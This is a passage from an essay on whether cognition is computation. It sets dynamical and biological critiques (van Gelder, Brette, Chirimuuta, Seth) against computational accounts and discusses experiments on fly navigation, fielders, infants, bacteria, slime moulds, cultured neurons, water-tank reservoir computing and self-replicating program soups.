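A hypothesis about a particular computation is fairly easy to test and refute. If the fly's compass circuit adds up turns, its bump of activity should follow the fly's turns in darkness. It does so in flies walking on a ball, but Kim and colleagues found that it seldom did in flies flying on a tether. They suspect that the tether deprives the fly of signals from its halteres, small organs behind the wings that sense rotation. If so, the circuit works but lacks an input, though a test on freely flying animals could prove them wrong. According to the 2026 review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, the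 bump may follow only partly, jump or become unstable when experimenters make the fly's surroundings turn at a different rate from the fly. This is reasonable behaviour for a ring with two conflicting inputs, but it involves more than adding up turns.

The general claim that brains compute is harder to test, because a defender can always find some rule that fits what a brain did. To make it testable, we have to say in advance which features of the neural signals matter. If Piccinini is right that these are mainly the rates and timing of spikes, then two ways of producing the same pattern of spikes should have the same effect on what the animal does next. The experiments with light support this so far, since an artificial bump persists and drifts much as a natural one does. It would count against the claim if artificial patterns regularly led to different behaviour than matching natural ones.

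Some evidence already suggests that spikes and wiring don't explain everything. The fly model predicted that a neuron called Usnea was unimportant for feeding, but flies need it to feed. When the researchers disrupted the neuron's production of neuropeptides, feeding suffered just as it does when they silence the neuron. The model leaves out neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules that can spread well beyond a single connection. Shiu and colleagues also cite work on the roundworm *C. elegans* in which the wiring diagram alone poorly predicted how activity spreads between neurons, partly because of such signals.

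A computationalist can legitimately include a neuropeptide's concentration in a computational account of cognition if the molecule only carries a signal that something else could carry. This wouldn't be legitimate if the molecule's effects on a cell's growth, energy supply and survival were part of how the animal thinks, because another signal that followed the same rule couldn't replace those effects.

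## Explanations of cognition that do without computation

People often conclude that cognition is computation because they can't think what else it could be. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered an alternative in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* He proposed dynamical explanation, which uses equations to describe how linked quantities change together over time, without appealing to symbols or rules. His main example was the centrifugal governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

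### The steam-engine governor

An eighteenth-century mill needed its engine to turn at a steady speed. The engine sped up whenever workers disconnected a loom and slowed down when the steam pressure fell, so something had to keep adjusting the throttle valve. Van Gelder describes roughly how a program could do it:

1. Measure the speed of the engine.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the valve.
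4. Move the valve and go back to step 1.

James Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps. The engine turns an upright spindle from which two hinged arms hang, each with a heavy ball at its end. When workers disconnect a loom, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. The rising arms pull on a linkage that partly closes the valve. Less steam then reaches the engine, so it slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens again. The arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and the device has no separate stages of measuring and calculating.

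If θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and ω is the speed of the engine, the arms obey this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The first term is the effect of the spin, which throws the arms outwards, where n is the gear ratio between the engine and the spindle. The second is the effect of gravity, g, which pulls the arms, of length l, back down. The third is friction in the hinges. At a steady speed the first two terms cancel, so cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms 30 centimetres long would hang at about 34° if the spindle turned 60 times a minute, and at about 53° if it turned 70 times. A second equation gives the engine's speed, which depends on the valve and therefore on θ, so we have to solve the two equations together.

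Van Gelder denies that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The two match only when the speed is steady, and while they are changing, each keeps altering the other. Unlike a list of steps without times attached, the equations can also explain why some nineteenth-century governors "hunted", making the engine repeatedly speed up and slow down. Better workmanship made this worse by reducing the friction that damped the arms.

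The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, since the valve responds to the angle and Watt linked them for that purpose. We can also state the governor's rule (close the valve as the speed rises) without mentioning spindles, and power stations now use electronic governors that follow rules of this kind. The governor is therefore a simple analog computer on the broad definition of computation. Van Gelder could accept most of this, because he was mainly attacking the idea that cognition is the step-by-step processing of symbols. His example refutes the claim that only a program that processes symbols in this way could do a job like the governor's. But keeping an engine steady isn't cognition, so we need cases involving people.

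### How fielders catch a ball

A fielder in baseball or cricket has to reach the place where a high ball will come down a few seconds later. A program might estimate the ball's speed and direction, calculate where it will land and send the fielder there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that there is an easier way. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. If the ball is going to land exactly where the fielder is standing, and we ignore air resistance, then

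tan α = gt / 2u

where t is the time since the hit and u is the ball's horizontal speed. So tan α rises at a constant rate. It doesn't if the fielder is in the wrong place, as we can see from a ball that travels at 15 metres a second horizontally and stays in the air for four seconds:

| Time since the hit | tan α if the ball will land 10 m in front | tan α if it will land at the fielder's feet | tan α if it will land 10 m behind |
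|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 seconds | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 3 seconds | 0.59 | 0.98 | 2.94 |

The tangent of the ball's angle of elevation, as the fielder sees it, is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from him. If the tangent's rise is slowing down, he should run forwards, and if it is speeding up, he should run back. If he keeps the rise steady, he will meet the ball, even with air resistance, because as the ball's height falls to zero, the tangent can stay above zero only if the distance falls to zero too.

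The psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders running forwards and backwards to catch balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of tan α close to zero. They didn't run to the landing place and wait, which we might expect them to do if they knew where it was.

A player who predicted the landing place could take much the same path as one who followed Chapman's rule. In 2009, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren used virtual reality to tell the two explanations apart. They changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, in a way players could not have predicted from the earlier flight. The players' movements fitted Chapman's rule, but not a calculation of the landing place or a rival rule based on keeping the path of the ball's image straight.

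This is good evidence that fielders don't do the calculation a programmer would probably think of first. But they may still be computing, since something in the fielder has to detect whether the ball's rise is speeding up and turn that into running. In 2016 Boris Belousov and colleagues treated catching as a problem of finding the best action under uncertainty. They found that Chapman's rule and three similar ones are the best policies for a catcher who has time to keep watching the ball. When reactions are slow compared with the length of the flight, the best policy is to predict instead. So a computational theory can explain both why the simple rule works and when fielders should abandon it.

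### Why infants reach for the wrong place

The second case seems to involve knowledge as well as movement. An experimenter hides a toy under lid A, a baby of eight to ten months finds it, and they repeat this several times. The experimenter then hides the toy under lid B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby often reaches for A. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who discovered this error, thought babies this age don't fully understand that a hidden object exists independently of what they do to find it.

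Esther Thelen, Gregor Schöner, Christian Scheier and Linda Smith published a dynamical explanation in 2001 that doesn't mention the baby's concept of an object. In their model, every direction in which the baby could reach has a level of activation, u, which changes roughly like this:

τ du/dt = −u + h + S + (the influence of other directions)

S is the input to that direction. The sight of the lids provides some input, hiding the toy adds a brief burst at B, and the memory of earlier reaches adds more at A. Nearby directions strengthen one another, while distant ones compete. The resting level, h, is low in young infants, so the activation at B fades once the toy is hidden. In older infants h is higher, and the activation can sustain itself through the delay. The constant τ sets how fast the activation changes.

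Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hiding gives B a strength of 1, which halves every second, while habit gives A a steady 0.3. A baby who can reach immediately will choose B. After three seconds B has fallen to 0.125, and the baby will choose A. If the hiding had been three times as noticeable, B would still be ahead at 0.375. In 2009 Melissa Clearfield and colleagues tested infants with delays of zero and three seconds and with cues that were more or less noticeable. As the model predicts, the infants needed a more noticeable cue to overcome the longer delay.

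Smith, Thelen and others had already shown in 1999 that infants make the same error when there is no toy and the experimenter only draws attention to a lid. Piaget's explanation does not easily account for this, because there is no hidden object for the baby to misunderstand. They also found that babies who sat for the A trials but stood for the B trial made far fewer errors. This makes sense if the error depends partly on the memory of a movement made in a particular posture.

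József Topál and colleagues found in 2008 that the experimenter's manner also matters. When the experimenter hid the toy without the usual eye contact and talk, ten-month-olds' error rate fell from 81% to 41%. They suggested that babies normally take the hiding as a lesson about where the toy belongs. Supporters of the dynamical model answered that eye contact and talk change how much attention the baby pays to each place. That may be true, but the model isn't easy to refute this way if its supporters can treat almost any influence as another input.

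It is also unclear what the model is an alternative to. In 1998 Yuko Munakata reproduced the error with a neural network that has two kinds of memory. Repeated reaches to A strengthen some of its connections, and the memory of the toy at B is a pattern of activity that fades. Her model is close to that of Thelen and colleagues, though she presented it as an account of how infants process information. The babies' errors support both models over Piaget's explanation, but we can't tell from them whether to call what the babies do computing.

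### Perceiving by moving

Enactivists, who see cognition as a kind of activity, put more weight on movement. They often cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so the two had similar views. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when approaching a surface and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had been carried did neither until they had spent about two days moving freely in the light.

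This result counts against the idea that seeing requires only enough visual input, but someone who builds learning robots would also have expected it. To learn how the view changes when it moves its legs, a system needs examples of its own movements paired with changes in the view, and the kitten in the basket had none.

### Brette on brains without programmers

Some critics argue less from rival models than from what kind of thing a brain is. Brette (2026), in *The Brain, In Theory, an excerpt*, argues that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer, because neither is programmable. A programmer can load different instructions into a computer or change a parameter and leave the rest of the machine as it was, but a brain has no programmer and no parameters to set. What neuroscientists call a parameter of a neuron, such as the strength of a connection, is living tissue that changes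 as the animal grows, eats and learns.

That is a good reason not to take the word "computer" literally, but many things that compute aren't programmable either, such as the lamp with the pull cord or an adding machine with fixed gears. Brette acknowledges this and says it is why people usually discuss whether the brain computes instead of whether it is a computer. He quotes David Marr, who developed the three levels for explaining a brain, as saying that calling the brain a computer "without qualification is misleading".

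*Brains beyond computers* (Brette, 2026) objects more generally to the engineering words that fill neuroscience, such as code, control and optimization. A machine is something somebody made for a purpose, using knowledge and planning. Brette finds it ironic that scientists who wanted to expel God from the study of the mind kept describing the brain as an artifact.

*Neural coding* (Brette, 2019) objects to describing the activity of neurons as a code. Suppose a neuron in an owl fires faster as a sound moves to the right. An experimenter may say that its firing rate encodes the direction of the sound. But the neuron also fires faster when the sound gets louder, so 50 spikes a second indicate a particular direction only to someone who knows that the loudness was kept fixed. The experimenter has that information, but the rest of the owl's brain doesn't. Brette calls the view he rejects "the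 bureaucratic model of the brain" and instead thinks of spikes as actions by which neurons affect one another.

This warning is sound for the many studies that find only a correlation between spikes and a stimulus. It applies less to the fruit fly's compass, which held an artificial heading and which other circuits appear to use for steering. We can think of those spikes as actions and still say that together they track a direction.

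Brette proposes starting from the processes and behaviours essential to living organisms, according to *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* (Middlebrooks, 2026). So far this is more a direction for research than a finished theory, and it doesn't yield anything as exact as the table for the fielder or the equation for the infants.

### Chirimuuta on useful simplification

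Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at Edinburgh, began her career building computational models of cells in the visual system. She accepts that such models are useful, but argues in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) that their usefulness doesn't show that the brain is a computer. Brains are too complicated to study without simplifying them. Cooperrider's *Why the brain is not a computer* (2026) lists three simplifying strategies she discusses: analogy, putting things into mathematical form, and reduction to simpler parts. The computer analogy lets scientists ignore most of a cell's chemistry and study only what the cell does with its inputs.

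The idea that the brain computes could be a convenient fiction, as the simple reflex was. Around 1900 many physiologists hoped to explain behaviour as a combination of simple reflexes, in each of which a stimulus leads by a fixed path to a response. This hope led to excellent experiments, some of the best of them by Charles Sherrington. Yet Sherrington called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction", because no part of a nervous system works in isolation.

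The complexity scientist David Krakauer takes the opposite view in Gallagher's *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information*, arguing that information theory can't be only a metaphor when it lets people build cochlear implants and control robotic limbs from the brain. A cochlear implant divides sound into frequency bands and stimulates the hearing nerve with at most a couple of dozen electrodes, whereas a healthy ear has thousands of sensory cells. Many users can still follow speech, so the pattern of signals must matter much more than the cells that produce it.

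Chirimuuta could fairly reply that users often need months of practice, so part of the success is due to the brain adapting to the engineers' signals, and the engineers needn't have found the code that the ear uses. I still think Krakauer has the stronger argument on this narrow point, because if hearing depended on the detailed biology of the ear's cells, no amount of practice with electrodes would help. But this is evidence about one pathway, and it doesn't extend to everything Chirimuuta thinks scientists leave out.

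### Minds and living bodies

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is probably a property of life rather than computation. In his view, the brain's most basic task is to regulate the body by predicting and controlling things like temperature and blood pressure, and conscious experience grows out of this regulation. Brain cells, unlike transistors, also keep themselves alive.

Seth (2026) doesn't offer this as an argument against machine intelligence. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he writes that present AI systems "are arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways" and will become more so. If he is right about consciousness, a machine could be highly intelligent and feel nothing. His account may still help to explain human intelligence, since fear, hunger and fatigue affect what people notice and decide. That would make the body part of human intelligence, but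 not a requirement for intelligence in general.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, divide theories that give biology a special role into two types. Type A theories hold that living matter adds nothing to what a system can do with information, but that only living matter is conscious. They argue that no experiment could support this, because a patient with a perfect chip in place of some brain tissue would behave and report exactly as before. Type B theories hold that biology makes possible information processing that machines can't match, a claim we can test.

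They are writing about consciousness, but the distinction works even better for intelligence. If intelligence is competence, a Type A difference can't affect it, since by definition such a difference leaves every ability unchanged. A Type B difference could, but its defenders would have to name the ability. It isn't enough to point out that brains use biology for something, because they also use it to add whole numbers, which calculators do without biology. Nor is it enough that brains vary continuously and may be chaotic. A digital model of the atmosphere can get the climate right even though it gets next month's weather wrong, because chaotic systems stay within limits that the model can reproduce.

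Bishop and Nasuto, who tie consciousness to metabolism, call their view non-computational physicalism. It allows for artificial consciousness, but only in a system with the right physical processes. Like Searle, they don't think a robot body would help by itself, because the program inside would still deal only with numbers. Following Lerchner, they call the idea that such a robot could be a subject of experience the "transduction fallacy." Their argument doesn't limit competence, since the robot might still catch every ball hit to it.

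Bishop and Nasuto also answer philosophers who say that computation is a real property of mechanisms in the brain. David Kaplan and Carl Craver require the parts of a good model to correspond to parts of the mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto reply that someone still has to decide where the mechanism ends and which physical differences count as different states. They are right, but the same is true of dynamical explanations. Van Gelder's equation includes the angle of the arms and leaves out the temperature of the metal, and the arms would rise with the speed whichever variables he chose.

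Their more interesting point here is that only some systems have a stake in their own survival. An engine that runs too fast is a problem for the mill owner but not for the governor, which has no interest in the engine's speed or in its own rusting. In Middlebrooks's *Brain Inspired*, the philosopher Andrea Gambarotto defends the related view that organisms have their own purposes and that cognition requires this kind of agency. Present machines lack cognition under that definition. But the governor keeps the engine's speed steady without caring about it, and other systems likewise needn't be worse at reaching a goal just because someone else set it.

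### The computationalists' answers

Computationalists can point to circuits that the idea of computing helps explain. Halassa's example in *Is the Brain a Computer?* is the retina. Many cells there respond to light in the middle of a small patch, and light in the surrounding ring inhibits them. If brightness is 10 everywhere, the cell in effect subtracts 10 from 10 and hardly responds. If an edge leaves half of the ring dark, the average brightness of the ring is 5, and 10 minus 5 gives a clear signal. An equation for the cell's voltage would describe the same events, but we need the subtraction to understand why the cell is good at finding edges.

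The neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated whether brains compute cognition, and whether "computation" is the right word for what brains do, in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2 December 2026).

Pitkow, who runs a laboratory that looks for the brain's algorithms, explained his approach in an earlier interview, *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains* (Middlebrooks, 2025). He wants to find a class of equivalent explanations for a behaviour and work out what they have in common, rather than identify the one true mechanism behind it. Watt's governor and a fast enough program could belong to one such class, because both keep the engine steady. This weakens the objection that an artificial network isn't built like a brain, since Pitkow doesn't claim that it is. He adds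 that two models may match on everything tested so far but differ on something untested, so a claim that they are equivalent can turn out to be false.

Pitkow also answers critics who say that animals are too messy to run good algorithms. Suppose food reappears in a box once a minute, and a monkey checks the box every ten seconds. That is a poor strategy for the experiment, but it would be a good one if food came back more quickly, as the monkey may assume. Pitkow's method, inverse rational control, works backwards from an animal's behavior to the assumptions and goals that would make it reasonable. But with enough freedom to choose the assumptions, we could make any behavior look reasonable. Pitkow denies that his method allows this, and we can check by testing whether assumptions fitted to one experiment predict what the animal does in another.

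He concedes that learning is "the biggest gaping hole in neuroscience". Artificial networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every connection in the direction that reduces the error. Brains don't do this, though they may approximate it, and changes in their connections depend largely on local activity. So the supposedly only possible approach doesn't yet explain how brains learn.

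### Different predictions or different words

Some of this dispute is about what "computation" means. *What do we mean when we say the brain computes?* describes a neuron's computation as the transformation of its inputs into spikes, which depends on the ion channels in its membrane. Watt's governor also computes in this broad sense, and no experiment could show that a brain doesn't. Ruffini, in *Computation & Consciousness*, thinks critics who say consciousness isn't computation rely on an ambiguity in the mathematical meaning of "computation".

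A middle position is that most of the critics' facts about the brain are right, but that what it does is still computation. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) summarises a paper arguing that brains compute in a way that mixes the discrete with the continuous, allows no clean division between software and hardware, and depends on the energy supply. According to SciTechDaily's *The Brain’s Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness*, flows of ions and continuous electrical fields are themselves the brain's basic computing operations. Brette could accept nearly all of these biological claims without calling the processes computation.

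More specific claims do predict different observations. When a ball changes course, a fielder who calculates its landing place should respond differently from one who follows its image, and the virtual reality experiment supported image-following. If a baby's reaching error came from a mistaken belief about objects, standing her up shouldn't make her reach more accurately, but it does. In both cases the evidence favoured the dynamical explanation over a specific account of what happens in the head, though a computational model could account for the same results. Computationalism is hard to refute partly because it can absorb its rivals in this way, but doing so makes the claim that only computation can explain cognition less informative.

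The largest disagreement that experiments could still settle is about the role of living bodies. If keeping oneself alive gives organisms an ability that no other system can have, engineers should keep failing to reproduce it, however much computing power they use. Jaeger and colleagues come closest to naming such an ability when they describe how organisms pick out what matters in a situation that nobody has listed in advance. A machine without a metabolism that did this as well as an animal would refute the biological argument about intelligence, but it would not affect Seth's argument about consciousness.

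## Experiments on brainless organisms, materials and digital life

Human brains are intelligent, and evidence from flies suggests that they also compute. Studying them therefore can't show whether computation is enough for intelligence. That requires cases where one might occur without the other, and researchers have looked for both computation and intelligence in single cells, neurons in a dish, a tank of water and populations of random programs.

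### How a bacterium compares now with a moment ago

A swimming bacterium climbs a chemical gradient by tumbling less often when food is getting more plentiful, so it has to compare the current food level with an earlier one. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland confirmed this in 1972 by rapidly mixing bacteria into a solution with more food, spread evenly so that no direction was better than any other. The bacteria still tumbled less for a while, as they do when heading towards food.

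Biologists later traced the comparison to particular molecules. In *E. coli*, surface receptors control an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a protein. The altered protein reverses the motors that turn the cell's tails, and the cell tumbles. When food binds to a receptor, the enzyme becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. Two slower enzymes provide the memory. One adds chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes tumbling more likely again, and the other removes them. The number of tags lags a few seconds behind the concentration of food, and the rate of tumbling depends on how the two compare.

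In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler explained why this works so reliably. Suppose one enzyme adds tags at a constant rate r, while the other removes them only from active receptors, at a rate b times the receptors' activity A. The number of tags, m, then changes like this:

dm/dt = r − bA

The number settles only when A = r/b, which doesn't include the concentration of food. However much food there is, the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling and can respond to the next change. In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues altered the amounts of the enzymes in living bacteria. This changed the usual rate of tumbling and the time the cells took to recover, but after a dose of food the cells still returned to the rate they had started from.

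We wouldn't have expected that from a list of the reactions, but it follows from the equation, which would also apply to any other molecules that affected one another in the same way. Engineers use a similar rule in cruise control, which keeps adjusting the throttle until the car's speed matches the setting, whether the road is flat or steep. A supporter of dynamical explanation could fairly claim the equation too. But to explain why the behavior it describes helps the bacterium find food, we also have to say that the tags keep a record of the recent past, which is a claim about information.

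*E. coli* also swims towards methylaspartate, a chemical that resembles one of its foods but can't nourish it. This is further evidence that the bacterium computes, since it responds to the signal whether or not it gets any food. The behaviour also shows how narrow its competence is.

### Slime moulds in mazes and traps

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould, a single giant cell that spreads as a network of tubes. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a small maze and then put food at both ends. Over several hours it withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes, until one thick tube joined the two pieces of food. It always kept the shorter branch when the choice was between 33 and 41 millimetres, but could keep either one when the branches were 44 and 45 millimetres long.

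The cell pumps fluid through its tubes, and a tube that carries more fluid gets wider. Atsushi Tero and colleagues modelled this in 2007. If two equally wide tubes, 33 and 41 millimetres long, join the same two points, the shorter one carries 55% of the fluid, because the flow through each is proportional to its capacity divided by its length. If each tube's capacity then adjusts to match its share, the shorter one carries 61% in the next round, then 66%, and 90% by the tenth. In 2012 Vincenzo Bonifaci, Kurt Mehlhorn and Girish Varma proved that a rule of this kind finds the shortest route in any network.

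Their proof is about the rule, so it also holds for a program that follows the rule. That is an advantage over a description of the cell's chemistry. But water running over soft soil also deepens the channels that carry most of it. A stream that settled on the shorter of two channels would be following a similar rule, and few people would call it intelligent.

Another experiment makes a better case for the slime mould. It leaves slime behind as it crawls, and it avoids places where it finds any. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues put a U-shaped barrier between slime moulds and some food, so that the direct path led into a trap. On a clean surface, 96% of them got round it in time. When the researchers had coated the whole surface with slime beforehand, only 33% did. The slime had the same chemistry in both cases, but on the coated surface it no longer showed where the organism had been. The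 slime works as a memory, like the marks a Turing machine leaves on its tape when it crosses off digits, and we wouldn't understand the result without knowing that.

Slime moulds can also anticipate regular events. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues kept some in warm, moist air and gave them three spells of cooler, drier air at regular intervals, such as an hour apart. The slime moulds slowed down each time. When the researchers then kept the air warm and moist, many of the slime moulds still slowed down at about the time the fourth spell would have come.

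The researchers propose that the cell contains many chemical rhythms with different periods, and that regular shocks bring those with a matching period into step. Calling this a prediction helps explain why it might be useful, but adds little about how it works. A child's swing also keeps time for a while after the pushing stops. Still, the same organism copes with mazes, traps and rhythms. If intelligence is competence across varied situations, a slime mould, unlike a stream, has a little of it.

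### Neurons that play Pong

In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes. The cultures contained 800,000 cells, according to Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*. They were connected to a simple version of Pong, in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by where and how often they stimulated the cells. Activity in two other areas of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

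Neurons in a dish can't want to win, so the researchers needed another kind of feedback. They based it on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same brief, regular burst. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and then the ball set off in a random direction.

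In 20-minute sessions, both the mouse and the human cultures made more hits in a row during the last 15 minutes than during the first five. Performance did not improve when the chip held only nutrient liquid, when random noise moved the paddle, or when cultures moved it without information about the ball. The human cultures started worse than most of the controls, so some of their improvement was catching up, but they finished ahead of all the controls.

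The researchers then varied the feedback. Cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback didn't improve. Cultures that received silence after a miss did better than those with no feedback, but only the original feedback produced a significant improvement during the session. The result with silence counts slightly against the theory, because silence is completely predictable, although the ball still restarted in a random direction. The cultures' scores didn't improve from one day to the next over three days of testing.

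The cells learned something, at least for a few minutes. Unlike the recordings from the fly's compass, the experiment doesn't reveal the procedure they followed. A material without neurons can also improve at Pong. In 2024 Vincent Strong, William Holderbaum and Yoshikatsu Hayashi connected a slab of polymer gel to the game, and its accuracy rose by up to 10% as charged particles moved inside it. The gel keeps a physical trace of where the ball has been. Kagan and colleagues' cultures also needed feedback on their actions, which suggests that they were learning in a different way.

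The word "sentience" in the title caused more argument than the results did. The paper defines the word as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, described a "widespread negative reaction" among scientists and objected that the claims were unsupported. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used the word in a deflationary, technical sense, just as their theory uses "surprise" to mean only how improbable a signal is. Kagan also told Scientific American that the neurons show no signs of consciousness.

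Kagan told journalists that by "sentient" he meant that the device takes in information, processes it and responds in real time. This definition is too broad, since many AI systems do the same, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre pointed out, and so does a ship's autopilot. "Intelligence" is easier to defend because the cultures improved with practice, though only at one very simple game. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the cultures showed "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

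Researchers have since given neuron cultures harder tasks. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* reports that Robbins and colleagues trained mouse brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, on a control task. A reinforcement-learning program guided the training, so some of the learning may have happened outside the tissue. *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* (Hashemi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Cortical Labs, the company behind the Pong experiment, showed about 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game *Doom*, "although not very well".

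### A bucket of water

Researchers can also use neurons without training them. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* describes Brainoware, a system in which an organoid receives electrical signals and a program learns to interpret its responses. Together, they can recognise speech. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) explains that this method, reservoir computing, trains only the readout, not the connections between the neurons. The method doesn't require neurons, since Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka had already used it with water in 2003.

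They fixed small motors to a transparent tank so that each motor made ripples, filmed the surface and turned each picture into a list of numbers, s₁ to sₙ. The readout multiplied each number by an adjustable weight and added up the results:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

If the total exceeded a threshold, the answer was "yes". This is essentially a McCulloch–Pitts neuron, which can't compute XOR directly from two inputs but could do so when the water was between it and the inputs.

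A simplified case shows how. Suppose that at one spot in the tank, crests from the left motor always arrive together with troughs from the right motor. Either motor alone disturbs the spot, but when both run, the waves cancel and the surface stays flat. The spot is therefore disturbed when exactly one motor is running, which is XOR, and the readout only has to give that spot a large weight. (The camera does part of the work, because it registers a crest and a trough alike as a disturbance.)

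For the speech task, different motors responded to different frequency bands in recordings of the words "one" and "zero". A word takes time to say, and the readout has no memory. But ripples last, so a single picture of the water's surface contains traces of sounds from a moment earlier. The readout made far fewer mistakes with the water than without it.

The water thus mixes the inputs and briefly stores them, and the readout picks out the differences that matter. Training changes the readout but not the water, which would have responded just as distinctly to an unrelated disturbance, such as a slammed door.

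The tank meets the main conditions that Putnam's rock fails. A different word would have produced different ripples, and the same readout works for every recording without anyone relabelling the states. The readout is also too simple to tell the words apart by itself. An undisturbed bucket has no inputs for its states to depend on, so it has no better claim to be computing than the rock does.

A pond in the rain is harder to classify, because its ripples depend on the raindrops and someone could film them. In *Exploring Cognition through Morphological Info-Computational Framework*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2024) cites an informal definition from a 2007 conference, which says that a body or material computes if the process serves a computational purpose, has clearly assignable inputs and outputs, and is programmable in a broad sense. The tank meets this definition, but the pond has no computational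 purpose until somebody gives it one. By her own broader definition, the pond and the still bucket also compute.

### Programs that copy themselves

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether self-copying could begin without anyone designing it or any reward for copying. They started with a "soup" of many thousands of programs, each made of 64 random bytes. A computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end and ran the result, which could overwrite any part of itself. It then separated the halves and returned them to the soup.

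At first little happens, because only about 2.7% of the bytes are instructions and the computer skips the rest. Agüera y Arcas describes one run in *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (Nautilus, 2024). Imperfect replicators were competing after about 2 million interactions, and a program that copied its whole length appeared at about 5.6 million. The basic copying method is a loop that copies one byte, moves on to the next and repeats. A program whose loop reads from its own half and writes to the other replaces its partner with a copy of itself.

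Replicators took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds of interactions. The researchers ran controls to find out where the replicators came from. Short runs rarely produced any, which suggests that they weren't present by luck in the starting bytes. If they had been, some should have spread early, as a hand-written replicator could when the researchers added it at the start. Replicators also arose without random mutation. The researchers concluded that the programs' changes to one another were mainly responsible.

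A follow-up co-written by Agüera y Arcas undercuts that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a replicator when it first appears, whether or not it spreads. They then compared the soup with the cruder method of generating random programs and testing each one.

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
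| The soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Plain random bytes did about six times worse than the soup at discovering replicators, but the best mixture did about fifty times better. The value 64 helps because a program's partner begins 64 bytes away. The people who chose that mixture knew what a replicator needs. Even so, letting programs run on one another has no special advantage for discovering replicators, though it is necessary for spreading them, because a program that never meets another can't overwrite it.

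Critics also ask how much of the copying was built in. In von Neumann's design, the machine that reproduces includes its own constructor, and the grid around it supplies only simple rules. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts this with self-copying programs, which rely on the host system to do much of the constructor's work. In the soup, the computer supplies an interpreter, a ready-made instruction for copying a byte, and a partner of exactly the right length.

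Whether replicators appear also depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas writes in Nautilus that life seems to need only an environment that can support computation, a source of noise and enough time. But no replicators appeared when he and his colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language that can express any program with a single instruction. They suspect that the shortest replicator in SUBLEQ is too long to arise by chance.

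*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the objection with 32-byte programs for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. The Z80 has an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and replicators that used it came to dominate. When the researchers removed it and similar instructions, programs evolved a loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time, though these replicators took over much more slowly. Replicators can therefore evolve without a block-copy instruction, but they still rely on a processor with built-in instructions for moving data.

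### Computing without intelligence

The Z80 programs were also given polynomials to evaluate. A program that evaluated one correctly on three inputs was more likely to interact with others, and so had more chances to copy itself. The first replicators to dominate used all 32 bytes for copying, so their computation could do nothing else. As they spread, the number of polynomials that the population could solve fell, and it recovered only after shorter replicators left room for other code.

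They didn't have to detect anything about their surroundings either. Knierim and colleagues' detector pairs each program with random bytes and passes it only if it copies itself reliably whatever those bytes are. This is a problem for Agüera y Arcas, who told Cashin-Garbutt that he isn't sure life and intelligence are different. If life begins with the first replicators, as he suggests, then either a copying loop is slightly intelligent or there can be life without intelligence. His definition of intelligence supports the second answer, because the loop doesn't model or predict anything.

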